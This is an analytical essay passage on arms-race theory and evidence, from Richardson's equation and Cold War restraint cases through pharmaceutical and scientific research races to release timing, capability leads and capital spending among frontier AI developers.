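His critics also had evidence. Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, argues that action and reaction were especially pronounced around 1970, when missile defences and missiles with several independently targeted warheads were maturing, and again in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when new intermediate-range missiles appeared. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term misleads as much as it informs, but described each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programmes. A War on the Rocks article accepts that states react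 to each other but denies that this is the dominant influence on their defence decisions.

The two sides may have followed different rules, which a single value of k for both would not capture. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the Soviets built up when the United States did, but also that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up". A country trying to catch up might well behave this way. The encyclopedia entry *arms race* reports that researchers have recently interpreted even the Anglo-German naval race as a calculated contest between a weaker challenger and a stronger state defending its position.

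### Explanations from inside the state

In *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975), Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued that what a government builds depends partly on its internal politics, not only on its rivals. They described weapons as the outcome of a long political process in which military services, laboratories, contractors, legislators and presidents want different things. The action-reaction account instead treats a state as a single planner who looks at the enemy and chooses a force.

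The rival still matters in such a process, because each group can use it to argue for what it already wants. In a later interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the missile gap arose from two separate estimates of the strategic balance, one by the air force and one by the Central Intelligence Agency. The threat a government reacts to may therefore depend on which office's estimate prevails.

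Congressman Les Aspin went further and said that the Defense Department's real competition was between the Army and the Navy, never with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter replied that rivalry among the services doesn't explain why spending should rise, since other officials compete for the same money and some are employed to cut spending. Internal politics can also slow a programme as well as speed it up, because bureaucracies are better known for resisting change than for rushing into it. While new missiles entered service, the United States retired nearly 1,500 medium bombers and most of its air defences.

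The British scholar Barry Buzan, in *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987), sorted explanations of this kind into three models:

- In the action-reaction model, states arm because other states threaten them.
- In the domestic structure model, the organisations that states create to compete, such as research laboratories and arms industries, acquire their own reasons to continue.
- In the technological imperative model, science and industry keep advancing whatever the military does, so a state has to modernise just to avoid having obsolete forces.

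Buzan treated the models as complementary. Rivalry may be the reason a government sets up a weapons laboratory, which then proposes new weapons every year because that is its job. In Richardson's terms, a reaction from years ago has become part of the current value of g. Technological advance, by contrast, is a common cause of arming on both sides.

How strongly a government reacts also depends on what it wants its weapons to do. A 1957 study by the US Navy's analysis group calculated that destroying enemy cities would take at most 1,000 megatons of explosive power. This requirement doesn't grow as the enemy builds more missiles, because the number of cities barely changes. Destroying the enemy's weapons would take at least 10,000 megatons, and that requirement would grow with the enemy's force.

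A civilian study group, the National Planning Association, took this reasoning to an extreme in 1958. It supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then need half a million to destroy the Soviet ones. If each side needs about ten missiles for every one its rival has, k is far above a and the equation explodes. Wohlstetter pointed out that half a million missiles would have cost more than the entire American national product, so the government would have given up the aim long before then. (He also noticed that the naval study expected its own strategy to make "ships and soldiers" more important.)

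### Testing Richardson's equation

Statisticians have tried to measure the reaction directly. In a typical test, they use a country's spending last year and its rival's spending last year to predict the country's spending this year:

spending this year = constant + b × own spending last year + d × rival's spending last year

If d is clearly positive, the country seems to be reacting to its rival. If b is large and d is close to zero, it seems to be driven by internal factors.

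Studies of the United States and the Soviet Union often gave little support to the action-reaction account. *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate* (1986), by Charles Ostrom and Robin Marra, noted that most of the recent studies had found no statistically clear link between American and Soviet defence spending. However, *Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (1992), by Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett, found that public opinion affected changes in American military spending from 1965 to 1990, but that Soviet spending, or the gap between Soviet and American spending, mattered more.

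Last year's own budget is usually the best predictor, mainly because governments change budgets slowly. They have to keep paying soldiers, maintaining bases and finishing ships that they ordered years ago. An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a country's desired budget follows the reactive rule, 0.8 × rival's budget + 1, but each year it closes only a tenth of the gap between its current budget and the desired one. Its budget then follows:

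budget this year = 0.1 + 0.9 × own budget last year + 0.08 × rival's budget last year

With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.08, the country's reaction to its rival is small in the first year but accumulates to 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8, as strong as before. If both countries' budgets start at 5 and the rival's drops permanently to 2, this country's budget falls only to about 4.8 in the first year. It reaches 4.0 after five years and 3.4 after ten, and eventually approaches 2.6.

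Such estimates are also imprecise, because annual data for the whole Cold War provide only about 40 observations. If the estimate of 0.08 had a standard error of 0.05, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.18, so it would not be statistically significant. With b fixed at 0.9, the eventual response could then be anything from −0.2 to 1.8, which is consistent with countries ignoring each other, following each other closely or being in an explosive race.

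The data on Soviet spending were also poor. In 1976, the Central Intelligence Agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet national income that went to defence, mostly because it had decided that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought, not because it had found more of them. Random errors in the figures for a rival's spending tend to push the estimated reaction towards zero. Researchers can use later, corrected figures, but these may differ greatly from the ones officials saw when they set the budget.

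Anticipation also makes reactions hard to identify. A government that expects its rival to start building in three years may start now, so its spending rises first and the reaction appears to come before its cause. If both governments anticipate each other correctly, their spending may move together, as it would under a common cause. A weak coefficient on the rival's past spending is therefore poor evidence for the internal-driver account, and a strong one can arise even when neither government is reacting to the other.

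### The bomb project after Germany

A rival's disappearance is easier to interpret than a regression, because the reaction and internal-driver accounts predict different responses to it. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

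The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of that year because its original purpose was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity, as they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would harm their careers. These are mostly internal drivers. The government had also spent about two billion dollars on the project, which was nearly finished.

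The case does not show that the project would have started without a rival. After Germany's defeat, the United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. But the race against Germany, which had motivated many of the scientists, was over, and the work did not slow down. By then, it would continue unless somebody decided to stop it.

### When one side held back

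Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), critics of the action-reaction account, dispute what they call the "inaction-inaction" narrative, the belief that rivals would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States did, in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. Their institute supports American nuclear modernisation and so has an interest in this conclusion, but readers can check the claim against several Cold War cases.

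| Restraint | What the country gave up | What the other side could see | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped test explosions | Large tests, but not preparations for them or some small underground tests | All three held back for almost three years, then the Soviet Union resumed and the United States followed within weeks |
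| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | The whole offensive programme and its stockpile | The announcement and the destruction of stocks, but not the absence of secret work | The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons and secretly expanded its programme |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | The United States withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons and took bombers off alert | Changes in deployment, but not reliably the destruction of warheads | The Soviet Union announced similar steps eight days later |

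The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, after finishing a series of tests, while the United States and Britain went on to complete theirs. The Soviet Union tested again that autumn, and all three countries stopped only in November. During the moratorium that followed, any of them could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere almost immediately. But at the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion in history. It had prepared for these tests while the moratorium was still in force. Preparations took much longer to detect than tests, so a country that had prepared in secret gained a head start over one that had not.

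President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was more complete. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use, so it gave up little. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and had no inspections, but at about the same time the Soviet government created a large network of nominally civilian laboratories to develop the weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

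One explanation is that Soviet officials suspected the Americans of hiding a programme of their own. If so, they were reacting to a threat that did not exist, and better verification might have helped. Another is that prominent Soviet biologists saw military money as a way to build up molecular biology, which had suffered badly under Stalin. In that case the programme had domestic causes and would probably have grown whatever Nixon did. Both explanations may be true, but neither supports the idea that a sincere example is enough to make a rival show restraint.

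The 1991 initiatives look like the clearest case of matching, though the cuts also had an obvious common cause. President Bush announced his on 27 September without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments feared losing control of warheads scattered across a disintegrating state. Gorbachev already wanted to bring these weapons home, and Bush's announcement made that easier. A first move may work best when the rival has its own reasons to stop and only needs political cover. Outsiders could not later confirm how many of the promised warheads Russia destroyed.

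The remaining case of restraint is hypothetical. In October 1949, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in both cases. The United States would have given up an early lead in a far more powerful weapon, and the Soviet Union could not have verified that American research had stopped.

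Sakharov's inside knowledge of the Soviet programme supports his view, as does the fact that the programme began before Truman's decision. Still, his view is one scientist's judgment, written decades later, about what a dictator would have done. It also doesn't settle whether the United States should have waited. Herbert York, a former director of an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could have delayed its own bomb without falling dangerously behind, because it could have responded quickly to a Soviet test. Sakharov and York can both be right, since restraint may fail to slow a rival and still do the leader little harm.

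### From states to companies

The distinction between a fixed target and a moving one also applies to companies. A developer that wants a model good enough to cure a disease needs a certain capability whatever its competitors have, while one that wants the best model on the market has to speed up whenever a rival does. Most frontier developers seem to want both, so they might speed up a lot in response to rivals near a product launch and hardly at all in long-term research.

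Like states, AI developers make spending commitments that are slow to change. In a regression, a developer's past budget would probably explain most of its yearly spending, even if the developer reacted strongly to rivals. But the timescales differ, since the test moratorium lasted almost three years and Anthropic's pause was planned to last about six weeks, less time than most of the reactions in the Cold War record took.

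The moratorium also suggests that restraint on releasing models would be easier to monitor than restraint on internal training and research. Everybody notices a released model, as they do a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Internal work is easier to hide, like the preparations that the Soviet Union concealed. Companies could therefore keep limiting releases for a long time while the gap between their private and public capabilities widened.

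The US decision to abandon biological weapons is a poor guide to what a company would lose through restraint. The United States lost little, while a frontier developer that withholds its best model gives up revenue it may need to pay for its chips. Its customers and engineers can also move to a competitor within days. Unlike a government, which still collects taxes if it falls behind in an arms race, a company that falls behind may run out of money and have to drop out.

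On the other hand, companies are subject to governments. A state can order every developer on its territory to admit inspectors or obey a common rule, whereas no authority could send inspectors into Soviet laboratories against Moscow's will. Rival companies in one country could therefore have assurances that the superpowers never had. American and Chinese developers still face the superpowers' problem, because no single government can compel both.

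There are also more frontier AI developers than there were superpowers. McNamara could attribute most large changes in the threat to one opponent, and Gorbachev was responding to one rival's offer in 1991. A developer has several rivals, any of which might keep building when others cut back, as Brown said the Soviet Union did.

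## What studies of commercial research races found

Reactions between companies are as hard to identify as reactions between states. In *Oligopolistic Reaction and Multinational Enterprise* (1973), Frederick Knickerbocker found that American companies in oligopolies, markets with a few large sellers, tended to follow their competitors into foreign countries. Matching a rival's move gives a company some protection against being left behind, because both companies benefit if the new market does well and both lose money if it does badly. However, he observed this pattern in growing economies, and growth could have attracted each company even if it had known nothing about its competitors' plans.

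### Separating reaction from opportunity

Suppose a university laboratory discovers an enzyme that raises blood pressure, and two drug companies each spend $10 million more on research into it. They may be racing each other, or each may be responding only to the discovery.

A researcher can try to subtract the part of the increase that the discovery explains, but this requires a good measure of how promising the discovery looked to each company. If the measure accounts for only $6 million of the increase, the other $4 million still appears at both companies at the same time and looks like reaction. A researcher can also miss a real reaction by attributing both increases to the discovery when one company invested because of it and the other invested because its rival had.

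A better design uses an event that changes one company's pace and affects its rivals only through that change. Some economists have used research tax credits in individual American states, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others. For a study of restraint, the ideal event might be a fire at one AI developer's data centre. Rivals would learn nothing about AI from the fire, so it would affect them only by slowing that developer, as long as they could not hire its idle staff or buy its unused chips.

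### Drug discovery

Economics textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies pursuing the same molecule. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested whether drug companies behave this way. Ten large firms gave them confidential records covering more than 17 years of spending and results for individual research programmes, such as work on one class of blood pressure drug. Programme records are much more useful here than company budgets, because two companies with similar budgets may be working on different diseases.

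Cockburn later explained the test in a chapter of *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Sussex and Marchant, 1999). He compared a research race to the Klondike gold rush, where prospectors all headed for the same place when somebody announced a find, and each nugget one of them dug up left fewer for the others. If drug companies were racing in this way, rivals would increase their spending on the same programmes together, and one firm's discoveries would make its competitors' research less productive.

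To account for common opportunities, Cockburn and Henderson looked for scientific events that might prompt every firm to invest. Their most successful method was to treat the publication of each year's 100 most cited life sciences papers as such events.

Neither prediction held. Rivals' spending was only very weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared after controlling for technological opportunity. Year-to-year changes in their spending were not correlated. The best predictor of a firm's spending on a programme was its spending the year before. Rivals' discoveries seemed to help a firm. When its competitors produced 10 percent more than the average number of important patents per research dollar, the firm itself produced about 2 percent more.

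Cockburn and Henderson did not rule out strategic behaviour, but concluded that firms were not simply matching each other's investments. Cockburn gives the example of a runner with a 20-metre head start who speeds up whenever the runner behind does. The second runner may sensibly give up, in which case their speeds would not rise together even though each was watching the other. Similarly, if some drug companies respond to a rival by spending more and others by spending less, the average response could be close to zero.

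As with military spending, slow budget changes could also hide a large eventual response to rivals. Cockburn says that a programme's funding is typically fairly smooth over three to five years. The study is therefore better evidence against quick matching than against gradual reaction. It also covers only the search for promising drugs, not the later trials in patients. Four drug companies helped to fund it, and the industry had an interest in the result because critics accused it of wasteful duplication.

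### Disk drives

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found more evidence of racing among manufacturers of computer disk drives. He tested whether a firm's position relative to the technological leader helped explain its decision to innovate, controlling for technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms. Firms behind the leader innovated more.

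Lerner's result is the opposite of what Harris and Vickers predicted, which was that the leader makes more effort than the follower. It fits Jennifer Reinganum's theory, in which a leader has less to gain from a new product than a follower does, because the product would partly replace the leader's own sales, while a follower's would mostly take sales from other firms.

Followers may also innovate more because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. They can see what the leader has achieved, and they have more room to improve. But Lerner found that the pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. In both situations, a firm has less reason to respond to a particular rival. If easier catch-up were the only explanation, it is not obvious why these conditions would matter.

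Lerner's result may be consistent with Cockburn and Henderson's, because they tested whether a firm's spending rises and falls with its rivals' spending, while he tested whether a firm's position affects its chance of innovating. A disk drive maker could work hard because it was behind and still ignore yearly changes in the leader's spending. So his study does not directly show what followers would do if a leader paused. Their effort might fall as they caught up, but they would also have a chance to take the lead.

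### When a competitor's drug fails

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied what drug developers do when a competitor abandons a project. He followed 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger measured how often companies dropped their own projects in the two quarters after a competitor's failure. He compared this with the rate for projects of the same age and for the same disease that had not had such news.

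The response depended on what the failed drug had in common with the company's own:

| The competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | 109% increase |
| Different disease but same mechanism | 17% increase |
| Same disease but different mechanism | No significant change |

On average, companies dropped 1.2 percent of projects per quarter, so an increase of 109 percent would raise this to about 2.5 percent.

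In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own drug, which used the same mechanism against the same cancer, and cited epacodastat's failure. Bristol-Myers also stopped three trials of a similar drug.

A common cause could produce the same pattern, because two drugs that work the same way may fail for the same reason. Krieger tried to rule this out by focusing on projects that were less likely to have failed on their own, and the pattern remained. If the drugs had been failing at about the same time, companies might also have dropped more projects in the three quarters before a competitor's announcement, but they did not.

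When a rival's failed drug treats the same disease through a different mechanism, a company loses a competitor but learns little about its own technology. This is the closest case to a rival slowing down without giving a technical reason. Such failures probably had only a small average effect on whether companies dropped their own projects. Krieger's 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly a 14 percent fall in the exit rate to a 5 percent rise. In markets with few competing projects, however, companies became significantly less likely to drop theirs after such a failure, because each had more to gain when a competitor left.

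The study measures whether companies continued their projects after a rival left, not how fast they worked. A company that continued might have slowed down or sped up, and the exit rate would not show either change.

The results suggest that an AI developer's pause would influence rivals more if the developer had found a specific flaw in a method they all use than if it simply wanted to go slower. Even then, a rival that had already tested its own model extensively might trust its own evidence over a competitor's warning. Krieger found that companies with drugs in phase III, the final stage of trials, did not respond to competitors' failures in phase II.

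### Hurrying without seeing the rival

Scientists may hurry because they fear a rival is close to the same result, even if they don't know how far any rival has got. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure's quality on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can show.

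Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting how many citations the structure would receive, based on what researchers would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be in a race with another team than those at the 10th. Researchers finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of the resulting structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

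Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, since important proteins might be harder to study, and the results barely changed. They also looked at publicly funded structural genomics groups, which aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. As a protein's potential rose, quality fell less in these groups than among other scientists. Difficulty alone should have affected both groups in the same way.

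They also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers in several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks when they believed competition was strong. Because of this random assignment, a common opportunity cannot explain the difference, although survey answers may differ from behaviour in a laboratory.

Rivalry matters here, but it belongs in Richardson's g (the constant term) rather than k (the reaction to a rival's level), because a team that cannot see its competitors' progress cannot match their speed. If one team took another two months, the others would not know and would have no reason to slow down. Internal drivers and rivalry are also hard to separate, because a project important enough to attract one scientist also attracts competitors.

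The prize for coming first is smaller than this behaviour might suggest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same field, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though winners received more attention. Later researchers recover most of the quality lost to rushing, but they usually have to run an entirely new experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

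### How frontier AI differs

The number of rivals matters less than how directly they compete. In another chapter of Sussex and Marchant's collection, the economist John Sutton argues that the drug industry consists of many separate markets, because a patient who needs aspirin has no use for an excellent ulcer drug. A firm that outspends its rivals on research can therefore win only a limited number of extra customers. Sutton contrasts this with large passenger jets, where buyers want much the same thing and a better aircraft can take many customers from its rivals, so research spending is much more likely to escalate.

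Frontier AI seems more like the jet industry than the drug industry, because a few developers sell general-purpose models to many of the same customers. A developer therefore has more reason to react to a rival than a drug company does. This makes Cockburn and Henderson's result a weaker guide to AI, and Krieger's finding about markets with few competitors more relevant than his average across all markets. It also suggests that a developer might continue when a rival stops.

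Progress is much easier to see in drug trials than inside an AI company, because drug developers have to register their trials publicly, and investors and specialist services watch for failures. Rivals might therefore respond less to a pause at an AI developer than Krieger's figures suggest, because they would learn of it later or doubt that it was real. Hill and Stein's scientists are a better comparison for research inside AI companies, because they also work without seeing their competitors' progress.

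Copying is also faster in AI. Adrian Towse and Trevor Leighton, also in Sussex and Marchant's collection, examined 19 new types of drug sold in Britain and found that in the 1990s the first drug of a new type had the market to itself for an average of two years. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones. Developers that can respond within months might react to each other more than Cockburn and Henderson's annual budget data suggest.

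Fast copying also makes a pattern like Lerner's harder to interpret in AI, because followers might advance faster than the leader by imitating the leader's work, even if being behind does not make them try harder.

It is less clear whether being first is worth more in AI. Thompson and Kuhn studied patent races across many industries and found them particularly common in information technology. They estimated the effect of winning with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, and found that winners did more follow-on innovation. An AI developer might gain even more from an early lead if its best model helps to build the next one. In that case, Hill and Stein's estimates of rushing, which come from a field with modest penalties for losing, could be too low for AI. But a developer could also lose its advantage quickly, because customers can switch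 easily.

None of these studies includes the shared danger central to the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh. When a drug fails, its developer loses money, but competing companies are not destroyed. The companies Krieger studied therefore had little reason to stop because of a shared risk, and their tendency to continue after a competitor left may be a poor guide to how developers who fear a catastrophe would act. Hill and Stein found that later work recovers most of the quality lost in a race, but this is less reassuring when the danger is shared. Other scientists can repeat a rushed experiment, but a catastrophe caused by a rushed AI system might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

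## AI releases, spending and capability trends

Outsiders can see when an AI company releases a model, how the model scores on tests and roughly how much the industry spends on chips and data centres. Since they cannot watch the research inside the company, these public records are the obvious place to look for signs that developers react strongly to each other.

### Releases that come close together

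On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work, within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). OpenAI's release came second, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026). In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic launched its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

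On 16 July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) counts both releases among the competitive responses to K3. He mentions speculation that American developers hold finished models in reserve to release when a competitor advances. He writes that the July sequence is consistent with this, but that "no public evidence confirms it".

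No developer trains a frontier model in eight days, so releases this close together could show that developers consider rivals when choosing release dates, but not that they develop models faster because of rivals.

Even the release date of Opus 5 looks ordinary. According to dates listed by the research organisation Epoch AI, it came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and the three previous gaps between Opus models were 73, 70 and 42 days. K3 had not taken the lead from Anthropic either. Taboga reports that it ranked third on a widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 matched Opus 4.8 at a lower price, so Anthropic had some reason to replace that model quickly.

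### What chance alone would produce

Suppose each developer releases a model about every 56 days, at random times independent of other developers' releases. In the seven-day window centered on one developer's release, a given rival would make 7/56 = 0.125 releases on average. The probability that it makes at least one is 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 12 percent.

With five such rivals, the average rises to 0.625 releases, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.625), or about 46 percent. Even if every developer ignored the others, nearly half of all releases would come within three days of a rival's, and journalists could report many of these coincidences as rivalry.

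Epoch's list gives real dates to compare this with. It covers models that Epoch has scored, up to 13 August 2026. The table shows Anthropic's seven release dates in that part of the year. The last column covers Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Anthropic's release | Days to OpenAI's nearest release | Other rivals' releases within three days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 0 | None |
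| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 February | 12 | Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 7 | Grok 4.3 Beta |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 23 | None |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 30 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 30 June | 9 | None |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 15 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

OpenAI had six release dates in the same period, somewhat more than one every 56 days. At that rate, chance would put an OpenAI release within three days of about 1.2 of Anthropic's seven, and the actual number was one. For all five rivals together, chance would give about 3.5, and the actual number was four. With a wider window of a week on either side, the OpenAI count is still below the number expected by chance, at two against 2.3.

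The same-day launch in February is also less surprising than it seems. If OpenAI picked its dates at random from the whole calendar, the chance of at least one exact match with Anthropic would be about 17 percent. But all six of OpenAI's dates and six of Anthropic's seven fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If both companies choose at random among Tuesdays and Thursdays, the chance of a match rises to about 45 percent, so a shared scheduling habit can make launches coincide even if neither company is reacting to the other.

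A gap of minutes is much harder to explain by chance, unless both companies also favour the same hour. OpenAI may well have timed its announcement to follow Anthropic's. If so, it reacted by choosing when to announce a model it had already finished.

Stronger evidence of reaction would require a rate clearly above the 12 percent baseline, and one pair of companies produces too few releases to show this. If rivalry doubled the rate to 24 percent, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would need about 55 releases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At one release every 56 days, that would take more than eight years. Researchers could pool several developers, as *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does when it uses 29 frontier releases by five developers to study share prices. But the pooled pairs would overlap, so one busy week for the industry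 would be counted many times.

The order of releases would be more informative. If the timing were chance, OpenAI's releases should fall just before Anthropic's as often as just after, whereas a company that reacts to its rival should mostly release second. Planned dates would be better still. One case of a company bringing forward a date it had set before its rival's release would be stronger evidence than a dozen pairs of releases that fell close together. Companies rarely publish such plans, although some executives have explained particular release decisions.

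### Who leads and for how long

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

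In many of these changes, a company overtook its own model rather than a rival's, so "changed hands" can mislead. Epoch's September 2026 data also contain 17 new leading models since February 2024, though perhaps not exactly the same ones. OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 cases, and the lead passed to a different company in the other nine.

Some of the changes may not be real. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data but was 0.3 points behind in an earlier edition of the index. The uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that one model is better.

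If a rival's advance makes a developer hurry, the developer should retake a lost lead faster than it beats its own model when it is already ahead. OpenAI is the only company with enough cases to check. In the September data, it lost the lead to a rival and regained it four times. This took 40, 84, 16 and 23 days, a median of about 32 days. When it already held the lead, it took a median of about 56 days to beat its own model.

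This comparison isn't good evidence that OpenAI speeds up when it falls behind. A rival's model usually arrives when OpenAI is already partway to its next one, so the remaining wait is shorter even if OpenAI changes nothing. Measuring from OpenAI's own previous record avoids this problem. In the three most recent cases, that gap was 122, 120 and 65 days, which is longer than usual. But this doesn't show that OpenAI slowed down, because a rival has more opportunity to take the lead during a long gap. Four cases are too few to show whether OpenAI speeds up or slows down in response to rivals.

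### Why a straight line fits every account

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. The 13 models that set records since then all lie within about 2.2 points of the line, or roughly eight weeks of progress. There is no sign of a sudden jump after a rival's success followed by a lull.

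The trend steepened in 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The dates differ, but both analyses link the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini followed in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came in February. OpenAI's success showed every competitor that the method worked, which made their own research more promising, but it also gave them a stronger rival. The common-cause and action-reaction accounts therefore both predict a rush towards reasoning models within a few months.

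Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the acceleration in three of four measures, but not in the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have focused their training. Epoch notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress even if the underlying technology improves at the same rate. When it removed this effect by drawing a sloping line between successive records, the acceleration remained.

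A steady slope in capability could come from internal drivers if each developer kept adding chips and staff according to a long-term plan. It could also come from a common cause, such as methods that improve at a constant rate and spread to everyone. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. That trend would improve every developer's capabilities even if none bought another chip.

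Capability can also rise in a straight line when developers react to each other. In the earlier example with Richardson's equation, two developers that react strongly to each other settle at a constant speed of 5, as do two that ignore each other, so capability rises in a straight line in both cases. Reaction produces visible jumps only when something disturbs one developer and the other has not yet adjusted. If every small advance provokes another within weeks, the jumps are too small and frequent to stand out.

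The index can also hide changes in individual developers' pace because it tracks only the best model at any time. If three developers were almost level and one stopped, the other two would keep setting records and the trend would barely change. If one of those two doubled its speed in response, the trend would steepen, but the index alone would not show whether the stop or a new method was the cause. A researcher would need to track each developer separately.

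### Spending on chips and data centres

In February 2026, four cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*, a newsletter. By the spring, the figure had grown to $725 billion, 77 percent more than the $410 billion the four companies spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon later raised its own plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026).

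Fear of falling behind competitors could explain why four companies are increasing their budgets together, but so could the growth in demand they all expect, since they sell computing to many of the same customers. Amazon and Microsoft supply computing for other companies' AI work as well as their own, so their spending partly reflects orders from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 inadvertently tested what drives this spending. DeepSeek claimed to have trained the underlying model for about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, when estimates for other frontier models ran to tens or hundreds of millions. Analysts doubted the figure, but investors took it as a sign that the industry would need fewer chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January. If developers had been buying chips to reach a fixed level of capability,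 a cheaper method would have let them buy fewer.

They did not, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, although some of the later revenue came from orders that companies had placed before R1 appeared. Taboga explains the increase by the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource makes people use more of it in total. Cheaper AI attracted more customers, which gave each company a reason to expand whatever its rivals did. But a developer would also have kept buying if it wanted to stay ahead of competitors who could use the same cheap method. The episode is therefore evidence against a fixed target, but it is consistent with expansion driven by either demand or rivalry.

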